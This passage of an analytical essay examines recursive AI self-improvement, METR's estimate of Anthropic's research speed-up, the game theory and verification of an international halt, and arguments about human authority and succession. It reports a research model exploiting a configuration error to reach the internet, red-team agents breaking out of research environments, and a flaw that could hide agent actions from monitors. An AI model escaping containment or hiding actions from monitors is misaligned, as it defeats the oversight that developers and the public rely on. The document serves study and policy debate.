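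Anthropic had given the public a lower figure a few months earlier, stating in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both "not yet 2" and "about 2" describe 1.97 fairly, but they give readers very different impressions. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

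Later figures for the speed-up rose gradually, from at least 1.5 in the September document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that, shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already met that definition.

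That disagreement may arise partly because METR's factor of 2 covers all causes, while Anthropic's definition covers only the progress attributable to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR's range is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2.

Anthropic meant its threshold to give early warning, but the warning came late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. An earlier METR review (2026) had identified one way to miss such a warning when it criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff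 survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In May, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into the company's software. It put the code merged per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2021–2024 level. Researchers don't necessarily get eight times as much done, though. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which other work is a strict bottleneck. In that case, if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, even instantaneous coding could at most double their useful output. An eightfold increase would require them to have spent no more than an eighth of their time on anything but code. Otherwise, much of the extra code must be worth less than the code they used to write.

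The 26% figure for research that Claude "leads" has the same kind of limit. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But people still approve the work that Claude leads, so the share could reach 100% whether they chose every goal or no longer understood what they were approving.

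### Growing budgets and checkable tasks

Ball reads METR's findings as evidence of only weak recursion, partly because he suspects that people specified most of the tasks. He also points out in Hyperdimensional that inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) matters as well as training compute. Companies use it to write software, design experiments and produce training data, and they have expanded it enormously since METR's baseline period. Others objected more broadly that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

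This is consistent with METR's 80%, because AI systems doing research run on inference compute, and using more of it is one way for AI to contribute more. But if Anthropic doubled its pace by running many more copies of its models, the pace depends on its budget, and growth could slow when money or chips run short. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires AI progress to speed up without growth in such inputs, and METR's result doesn't show that it would.

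However, a budget is less of a limit if revenue from better models funds it. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, in which more capable AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, which produce more capable AI. They expect it to run more slowly than the loop inside the laboratory because it requires building data centres and power stations. Ball's argument therefore suggests that people would get more warning than they would from software that improves itself, as long as outsiders can see companies' research spending.

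Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, since the model is only one part of the system that made Anthropic's models better, along with researchers, managers, chips and automatic graders. Salvaggio argues that much recent progress came from a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check. This explains why mathematics and coding improved so much, and coding is the skill most relevant to building AI. But a model can't yet produce equally good signals for every other part of the process, such as deciding which question to study or when to abandon an approach, so people still supply them.

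The objection is strong against anyone who treats METR's doubling as proof that AI is about to run its own development. It is weaker as a prediction, because the missing signals are an engineering problem that well-funded companies are trying to solve. It is also useful to people who want warning, who can track which parts of the process still depend on human judgement and how quickly their number is shrinking.

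Salvaggio is also suspicious of the timing. METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, and a company that seems to be accelerating can expect a higher share price. McCandlish says that the process began earlier in the year and that METR had complete independence. The August report also counts against the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating, because the company gave the public a lower figure than the one METR drew from its private data, although Anthropic still chose which evidence investors could see.

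### A measurement that would separate weak from strong recursion

No published figure shows what would happen if people stopped guiding the work. A company could test this by giving AI agents a fixed amount of computing power and asking them to design a better version of a small model. Researchers would choose the questions, judge the results and redirect the agents as usual in half the trials, and would not intervene in the other half. If the unattended agents made almost as much progress, that would be strong recursion on a small scale, but if they stalled, the recursion would be weak, no matter how much of the code AI had written.

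The summer experiment with unpublished research questions was an early test of this kind. Its agents kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed, which suggested that recursion was weak. A larger test would itself be risky because it would deliberately run the loop that many people want to forbid. The experimenters would need to isolate the agents and keep the models those agents designed too small to be dangerous, so the result might not hold for the largest models.

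Strong recursion still wouldn't guarantee an explosion, since unattended agents could also run out of good ideas. To test for that, the experimenters would repeat the unattended trials with each new generation of agents and the same computing power. If capability rises from A₁ to A₂ and the growth rate changes from g₁ to g₂, then

λ − β = ln(g₂/g₁)/ln(A₂/A₁).

The exponent would be 0.2 if doubling the agents' capability made progress 15% faster, and −0.2 if it made progress 13% slower. Experimenters would have to detect these fairly small differences, but METR's 95% interval was wide, running from 1.5 to 2.8. They would also need a scale on which "twice as capable" has a definite meaning, which an index of benchmark scores doesn't automatically provide.

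They would also have to work quickly. During the roughly 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment, Anthropic finished training two more models. Unless a waiting period kept the newest model out of research until the trials were over, the results would apply to agents the company had already replaced.

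## Whether a halt would hold

If companies stopped making new programs, researchers would have more time to study each generation. Clune and many others expect the work to go on whatever anybody decides. The prediction that somebody will eventually build self-improving AI is hard to disprove, but it matters little to a person who only wants ten more years to prepare. The stronger claim that any agreement to stop would break down too soon to be worthwhile does count against a halt.

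People who believe AI development is inevitable may help make it so. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told the New York Times that those who create AI feel it is inevitable and feel helpless. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Such people are evidence against inevitability, since they would apparently accept a stop that applied to everyone.

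### Who does the research, and what it takes

Self-improvement has become an ordinary research subject. The magazine Foom reported that organizers of a workshop on it, planned for April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, told the magazine that it was "unconscionable" to treat the topic like an arcane mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, an organizer, agreed that they could emphasize safety more but thought the field was still at an early stage. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, has opened an RSI Lab for self-improving AI.

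These groups need very different amounts of computing power, which largely determines what an inspector could see.

| Who | What the work needs | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Data centres full of advanced chips, to train frontier models and run thousands of agents | Chip purchases and electricity use, but not what the chips are doing |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Rented computing power, including $410 million worth from Amazon | The cloud company's records |
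| Small groups such as the Darwin Gödel Machine team | An existing model and, in that case, about two weeks of computing | The model provider's logs, unless anyone can download the model |
| University workshops | Very little | Published papers |

Small groups depend on models that the large laboratories train, so the research may be easier to stop than the number of participants suggests. If those laboratories stopped, a university team could still evolve better software around an existing model, but it couldn't train a new frontier model. Nobody knows how far such a team could get, though the Darwin Gödel Machine improved a good deal without retraining its underlying model.

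Legal thresholds may also miss mid-sized companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules that Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026. They would cover only developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Recursive has announced $650 million in funding, so it could spend it all on research in a year and remain exempt.

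Anthropic expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall. If the requirement keeps halving every nine months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two and a half years and 1,000 in about five. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identified a related weakness. Most laws on frontier AI focus on the scale of pretraining, while companies increasingly improve their models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer.

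### Two versions of the race

Critics of a halt usually say that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that this depends on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the reasoning with a simpler version of the game.

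Suppose two equally capable countries each choose to race or to pause. Getting superintelligence safely before the rival is worth 1, and coming second is worth 0. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each country. A country that races alone comes first. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of coming first, but pausing together avoids the risk.

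A country that races alone therefore expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Each country expects 0.425 − 0.15C if both race and 0.5 if both pause. A country that pauses alone expects −0.15C, because it gains nothing and still bears its share of the danger.

| What a country does | Its expected result if C = 1 | Its expected result if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival races | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| Pauses while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.75 |
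| Races while its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pauses while its rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 0.275 each, although they would each have got 0.50 by pausing together. When C is 5, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Both countries then want to pause together, but they may end up racing because neither trusts the other.

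If r is the risk from racing, the first game turns into the second when

r(1 + C) > 1/2.

A government can have reason to keep to a halt even if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If it thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), it has to believe the risk is above 25%. A 15% risk is enough if C is above about 2.3, and a risk of just over 8% is enough if C is 5.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to come second. If the loser keeps 0.3 of the benefits instead of nothing, C only has to be above 1.3. By contrast, President Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that this sets the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

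The full model of Roussel and colleagues also covers cases where one country is ahead. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. With a wider gap, the leader may prefer to pause while the other country sees a chance to overtake. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes this situation and uses chip controls to try to remove China's chance to overtake, and that it would be better to make China more afraid of losing control. Both approaches could help, since a country that can't catch up gains less from racing.

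Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In the game, however, only the two governments' beliefs matter. The simple version also assumes that a joint pause removes the danger completely. If a 5% risk remained, C would have to be above 3.75 for pausing together to be better than racing alone.

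### What scientists have managed to stop

Biologists have tried several times to hold back their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying drug-resistance genes or genes from tumour viruses might escape. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

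The moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted only seven months, at a time when few laboratories had the skill to do them and most relied on public grants. Commercial pressure was weak, since Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize the technique, was founded only in 1976. Biologists also had a good idea of how to make the work safer, such as by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Asilomar is therefore better evidence for Amodei's waiting period than for a long halt.

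Restraint failed at first with heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants can inherit. An international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium. Governments never agreed on one, though many already had national bans. Nobody has publicly confirmed another case since the third child from He's experiments. In 2025, however, a start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

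He Jiankui needed only a small team and widely available tools, and the outside world found out after the first two gene-edited girls were born. Training a frontier model takes far more people and equipment, so an AI company would find it harder to hide. But He's breach directly affected three children, whereas a single company that broke an AI halt could put everyone at risk.

The closest precedent dates from December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by their shape, so they might not stop such bacteria. Natural predators might also fail to. The bacteria could reproduce, spread and evolve, and nobody could recall them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life. The group recommended that nobody create it without compelling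 evidence that it would be safe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as supporters of an AI halt also want. The group also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these might make longer-lasting drugs.

This restraint has held, but it hasn't been tested much, because the scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It also costs companies little, because a partly built mirror bacterium earns them nothing, whereas partial steps towards self-improving AI are profitable. AlphaEvolve, for example, has saved Google money. Biologists can also easily tell a molecule from an organism that reproduces, but AI researchers have no such clear line between weak and strong recursion.

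### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have nevertheless briefly paused some of their most valuable work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

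OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

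OpenAI announced the details on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The day before, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

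A leading company can therefore stop dangerous training within days and survive. But OpenAI had specific faults to fix and decided by itself when it had fixed them, so its pause is weak evidence about whether a halt would hold for years. In its November statement, OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

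Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. It also held back the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a six-month one. By his figures, American rivals are the more immediate obstacle to a longer delay, and Congress could bind them all at once.

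Outsiders have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show that investors tolerate caution.

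### Demands for a way to slow down

In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a temporary global pause, though Tech Trenches describes its pledge as applying only if every rival did the same. In July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the option to slow down. More than 1,300 signed it, according to Shapira (2026) in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. That option needs preparation, since governments can't agree overnight on what to measure and who may inspect it.

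*RSI Is the New AGI* calls a pause a bad idea that "empowers doomsayers", and recommends regulating dangerous uses while improving the underlying technology as quickly as possible. It treats true recursive self-improvement as distant. METR's November findings make that assumption harder to defend, though they don't show that AI can run its own development. Regulating uses would also do little to restrain a company that used a model only to build the next one.

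The US government showed that it can act quickly in June, when it banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model through export controls. Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube channel Doom Debates, said in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* that officials had acted "like a clown show", but he welcomed the ban as proof that a government can pause AI. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, worried that such unstructured action looks selective and makes technology companies mistrust the government. The ban concerned one model, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the ban is weak evidence of whether officials could keep a whole industry from training new models. The AI Futures Project believes that the government could require American companies to slow down today, with little preparation.

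### What inspectors could see

Earlier arms agreements mostly limited things that the other side could observe. The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. The SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model for a speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

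In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes evaluators embedded inside AI companies as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. This could work for American companies if they gave evaluators the access they have promised. It is much harder to imagine American evaluators working freely inside a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese evaluators inside an American one.

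Inspectors would probably have to count chips to enforce a halt between rival countries. *AI breakout time* (2026) borrows an idea from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise try to ensure that anyone who broke it would need a year to build a forbidden model. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip then performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so a country would need almost 80,000 hidden chips to train the model within a year. If the computing needed fell tenfold in two and a half years, the country would need only about 8,000 chips, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit.

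Counting chips would work less well against self-evolving programs that don't train new models, because a small, hidden cluster could run an existing model and evolve the software around it.

Even imperfect inspection can change the race. Take the first game, in which C is 1 and racing alone pays 0.70. Suppose inspectors detect a secret race with probability d, early enough for the other country to start racing on equal terms. The cheat then gets only 0.275. Its expected result is

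0.70 − 0.425d,

which is less than the 0.50 from a joint pause if d is above 47%. A halt could therefore hold between two governments that don't fear catastrophe very much, provided each thought it would probably catch the other in time. In the second game, where C is 5, each country should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 52%. If C is 20, a 14% chance is enough. Governments need less verification the more they fear the outcome.

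### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are not close to agreeing on a halt. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. His September essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, which The New Indian Express says range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

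Politicians on both sides responded badly to that essay. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to slow the frontier without letting China overtake the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI support three bills that would track Nvidia's AI chips abroad more closely, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that members of Congress were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that must pass by the end of 2026. These measures would make it harder for China to race, and perhaps make it less willing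 to negotiate. Chip tracking could also help verify a later agreement to limit chips, because that requires knowing where the chips are.

### Amodei's objections and the replies

Amodei's first reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" is the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first. This is a strong objection to a pause by American companies alone, but it doesn't apply to one that China also observes. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a halt is mainly about verification and diplomacy. If he wouldn't, his case against a pause has to rest on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. According to Mowshowitz, the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks AI can be safe or how he would discover that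 it can't.

Even a halt in one country may do less harm than Amodei fears. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and worse methods to steal. This helps as long as Chinese companies depend on American work, but it wouldn't stop them from continuing alone.

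Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Trying to align the models of that period was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. This is a good reason to value extra time more now than in 2023. But the same argument could justify postponing a pause at any point, since researchers will always be able to learn something from the next model that they can't learn from the current one.

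Some people want the leading companies to stop even if nobody joins them. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it, though he supports a global pause. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander reasons that a global pause probably won't happen, so people's survival may depend on how carefully the leading companies work, and removing the most careful ones from the race would be a mistake.

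Alexander thinks a very good version of that fallback would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a global pause to fail, but he rejects the idea that building something dangerous is acceptable because somebody else would build it anyway. He also thinks researchers who resign publicly make a pause more likely.

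In the two games above, a country that pauses alone always does worse than one that races alongside its rival. The practical case for stopping alone therefore depends on effects the games leave out, such as persuading a government to act or leaving competitors with less to copy. Häggström's moral case doesn't depend on them, since he thinks it is wrong to take part in the race at all.

Governments could test fairly cheaply whether inspectors would catch a cheat. They could ask the American companies to stop one kind of training for 30 days, place evaluators inside each company, and secretly authorize one company to continue on a small, harmless model. Repeated trials would give an estimate of d, the chance of detection. If inspectors usually found the secret training within days, the claim that no halt could hold would be much weaker, at least within one country. If they usually missed it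 even with full access to the building, a treaty with China that relied on satellites and chip records would have little chance of enforcing a ban on self-improvement.

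## Whether people must remain the ones who decide

Supporters of a halt and most supporters of limits want people to stay in charge of where AI research goes. Their usual reason is that people can notice and correct mistakes. This reason is instrumental, since it rests on what human decisions prevent, and it loses its force if a program would make fewer mistakes than people do.

To see whether people have any other reason to stay in charge, suppose a program decided which research the world pursues, understood the consequences better than anyone, and never made an error that harmed people. Nobody has such a program, and the experiments on evolved programs give little reason to expect one soon. If people would lose nothing by letting it decide, they need to stay in charge only until programs are reliable enough, but if they would lose something, better engineering can't settle whether they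 should hand over the decision.

It is already unclear what "better" means when people want different things. Suppose three equally large groups rank the uses of a research budget:

- Group A prefers medicine, then energy, then space.
- Group B prefers energy, then space, then medicine.
- Group C prefers space, then medicine, then energy.

Whichever option the program picks, two-thirds of the people would have preferred a particular other option. Even if the program predicted every consequence correctly, it would still need a rule for weighing the groups against each other, and whoever supplies that rule makes the political decision. An optimist could reply that one rule is morally correct and that a wise enough program would find it. The best-known argument against rule by experts doesn't depend on denying this.

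### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients do well to follow medical advice, for example, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

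He illustrates it with religion. If those who know the truth should rule, then followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who doubts it. Estlund thinks a justification for power must instead be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't list them all, but he excludes, for example, people who believe their race has a right to rule others. Someone who distrusts a program because she can't follow its reasoning isn't unreasonable in that way. Her doubt would therefore make the program's power over her unjustified, even if the program were right.

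Estlund doesn't think fairness alone justifies democracy, though. Choosing laws by coin flip would be fair, since no one would have any more influence than anyone else, but hardly anyone would accept it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken, but only because trials tend to get the answer right. In his view, democratic laws bind people because voting does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept.

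Votes may fail that condition if programs outstrip human understanding, because a vote has no special authority on a question that people can't judge any better than a coin flip. It could even do worse than the coin. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. Real voters don't judge independently, and Estlund doesn't rest his case on this calculation. But his theory gives much stronger support for people's authority to decide what AI is for, which they have some grasp of, than for their authority to decide whether a change in training is safe.

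The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Estlund's whole approach, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan later praised another reply, by the philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, which doesn't require him to claim that experts deserve power. Compared with a superhuman program, everybody might look incompetent.

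Brennan's argument is harder to answer than Caplan's, but it applies to people who decide badly, and nobody becomes bad at deciding just because someone better appears. A good surgeon is still fit to operate after a better one moves to town. Brennan's argument would apply to human decisions about AI only if they were poor by some fixed standard, and critics of the race between companies might say that they are.

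Daniel Viehoff opposes rule by experts on different grounds in *Authority and Expertise*. Obeying an expert helps people only if they follow the expert's instructions more reliably than they would act on the underlying reasons themselves. He also argues that people in a divided society will have reason to trust different experts, so no single expert gains authority over everyone. The same could happen with AI if one person trusted Anthropic's model, another trusted OpenAI's, and the models gave different advice. This objection depends partly on whether obedience helps people, so it would weaken if one program built up a long record that everybody could verify.

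### Decisions that people can contest

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extended Estlund's argument from experts to software. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in decisions. The software doesn't have to seize power, because people adopt it for its good results. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
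2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He starts with a harmless example, an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so workers can find things only by following the software's directions. They know what the system is for, but they couldn't do its job or check its choices. Danaher fears that courts and tax offices could come to work the same way.

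He thinks that when a tax office uses software to pick out likely tax evaders, the people accused must be able to examine and challenge the factors it used. It wouldn't be enough for people to know what the software does. This reason would still apply to the imagined perfect program, because a person facing punishment can demand an explanation even if she is guilty.

Danaher cares whether people understand a procedure, but he also judges it by its results. He grants that software may catch more tax evasion than an understaffed agency and might be less prejudiced than officials. People could reasonably accept some loss of understanding in return. How much they should accept depends on whether a decision has power over anyone. An evolved chip circuit coerces nobody, so his argument hardly applies to it. A program that spends public money on research, or decides which risks the public will run,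 is much more like the tax agency.

One remedy he considers is giving everybody a personal AI to explain the other AIs. He doubts it would work, because when people and computers teamed up to play chess, top players could handicap their teams by second-guessing the machine too often. People with AI assistants might likewise get better results by deferring to them, but understand less.

### What the living owe to later generations

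The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason that doesn't depend on voting or consent. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older ethics dealt mostly with people who live at the same time and can make claims on each other, but modern technology can change the conditions of life for people who don't yet exist and can't object. Jonas compared the duty towards them to a parent's duty towards a newborn child, who can offer nothing in return.

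Jonas derived a duty to act so that "genuine human life" can continue. He thought this required more than survival and comfort, because people's capacity to be responsible for something most needs preserving. A perfect program that made every important decision would leave later generations safe but with nothing important to be responsible for. Jonas also held that nobody may gamble the existence of humanity, and that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one.

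Jonas can't be against binding later people in general, since every generation limits the next. Parents choose their children's language, and voters inherit constitutions written by earlier generations, but people can learn another language or amend a constitution. Jonas can object only to irrevocable limits, such as a permanent transfer of power to a program.

Jonas's principle could also support obeying a program, because the duty to keep humanity going might favour obedience if the program were the only thing likely to prevent human extinction. Jonas also did not think that responsibility for the future required democracy. He doubted that voters would make large sacrifices for people not yet born, and considered whether an authoritarian elite might do better. Someone who shares his concern for later generations therefore still needs Estlund's or Danaher's arguments to explain why the people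 alive today should decide together.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also give up control without ever deciding to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen with no rebellion by machines and no sudden leap in their abilities:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
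2. They also do so because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these jobs, companies and governments that keep people in them fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the laws that might have protected jobs.
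6. People end up unable to influence what happens, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter.

The second step is the least familiar, because no society has yet done without human labour. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. The closest comparison is with states funded by oil. A government that doesn't need tax revenue from its citizens can ignore them, as long as it keeps the army and the elite loyal. But it still needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated security force might remove that check.

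Prosperity could hide the change. If the economy grew by 10% a year and income from work by 2%, workers would earn 81% more after 30 years, but their share of the economy would fall from 60% to about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People might still own shares or receive a basic income, hold elections and have better public services. But politicians might rely on AI to write the laws and even to explain them.

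In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but none that would slow it. Historically, people have organized against technologies that threatened them. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI will be enough to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives, and thinks the future could branch or reverse instead of following a steady decline.

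He is right that people would probably resist. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect economic pressure to weaken it. The outcome may depend on timing, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Early action may have lasting effects, as in Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example doesn't show that institutions would survive if workers were no longer needed.

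### The case for giving way to successors

Some people think humanity should welcome the loss of control. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as heirs to human culture, and thought people should help them and eventually step aside, as parents do. The comparison explains why someone might feel proud of a successor instead of defeated by it. But parents know roughly what kind of being their child will become, and a child can grow up without every other family having to step aside.

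Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose whether to see the result as their offspring or as something alien, and he encourages the more hopeful attitude.

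His first point is a real problem for anyone who says that "humanity" should decide. His last point is more doubtful, since the cleverest people don't usually run governments. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good.

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the moral argument that Sutton's leaves out:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
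2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and ageing.
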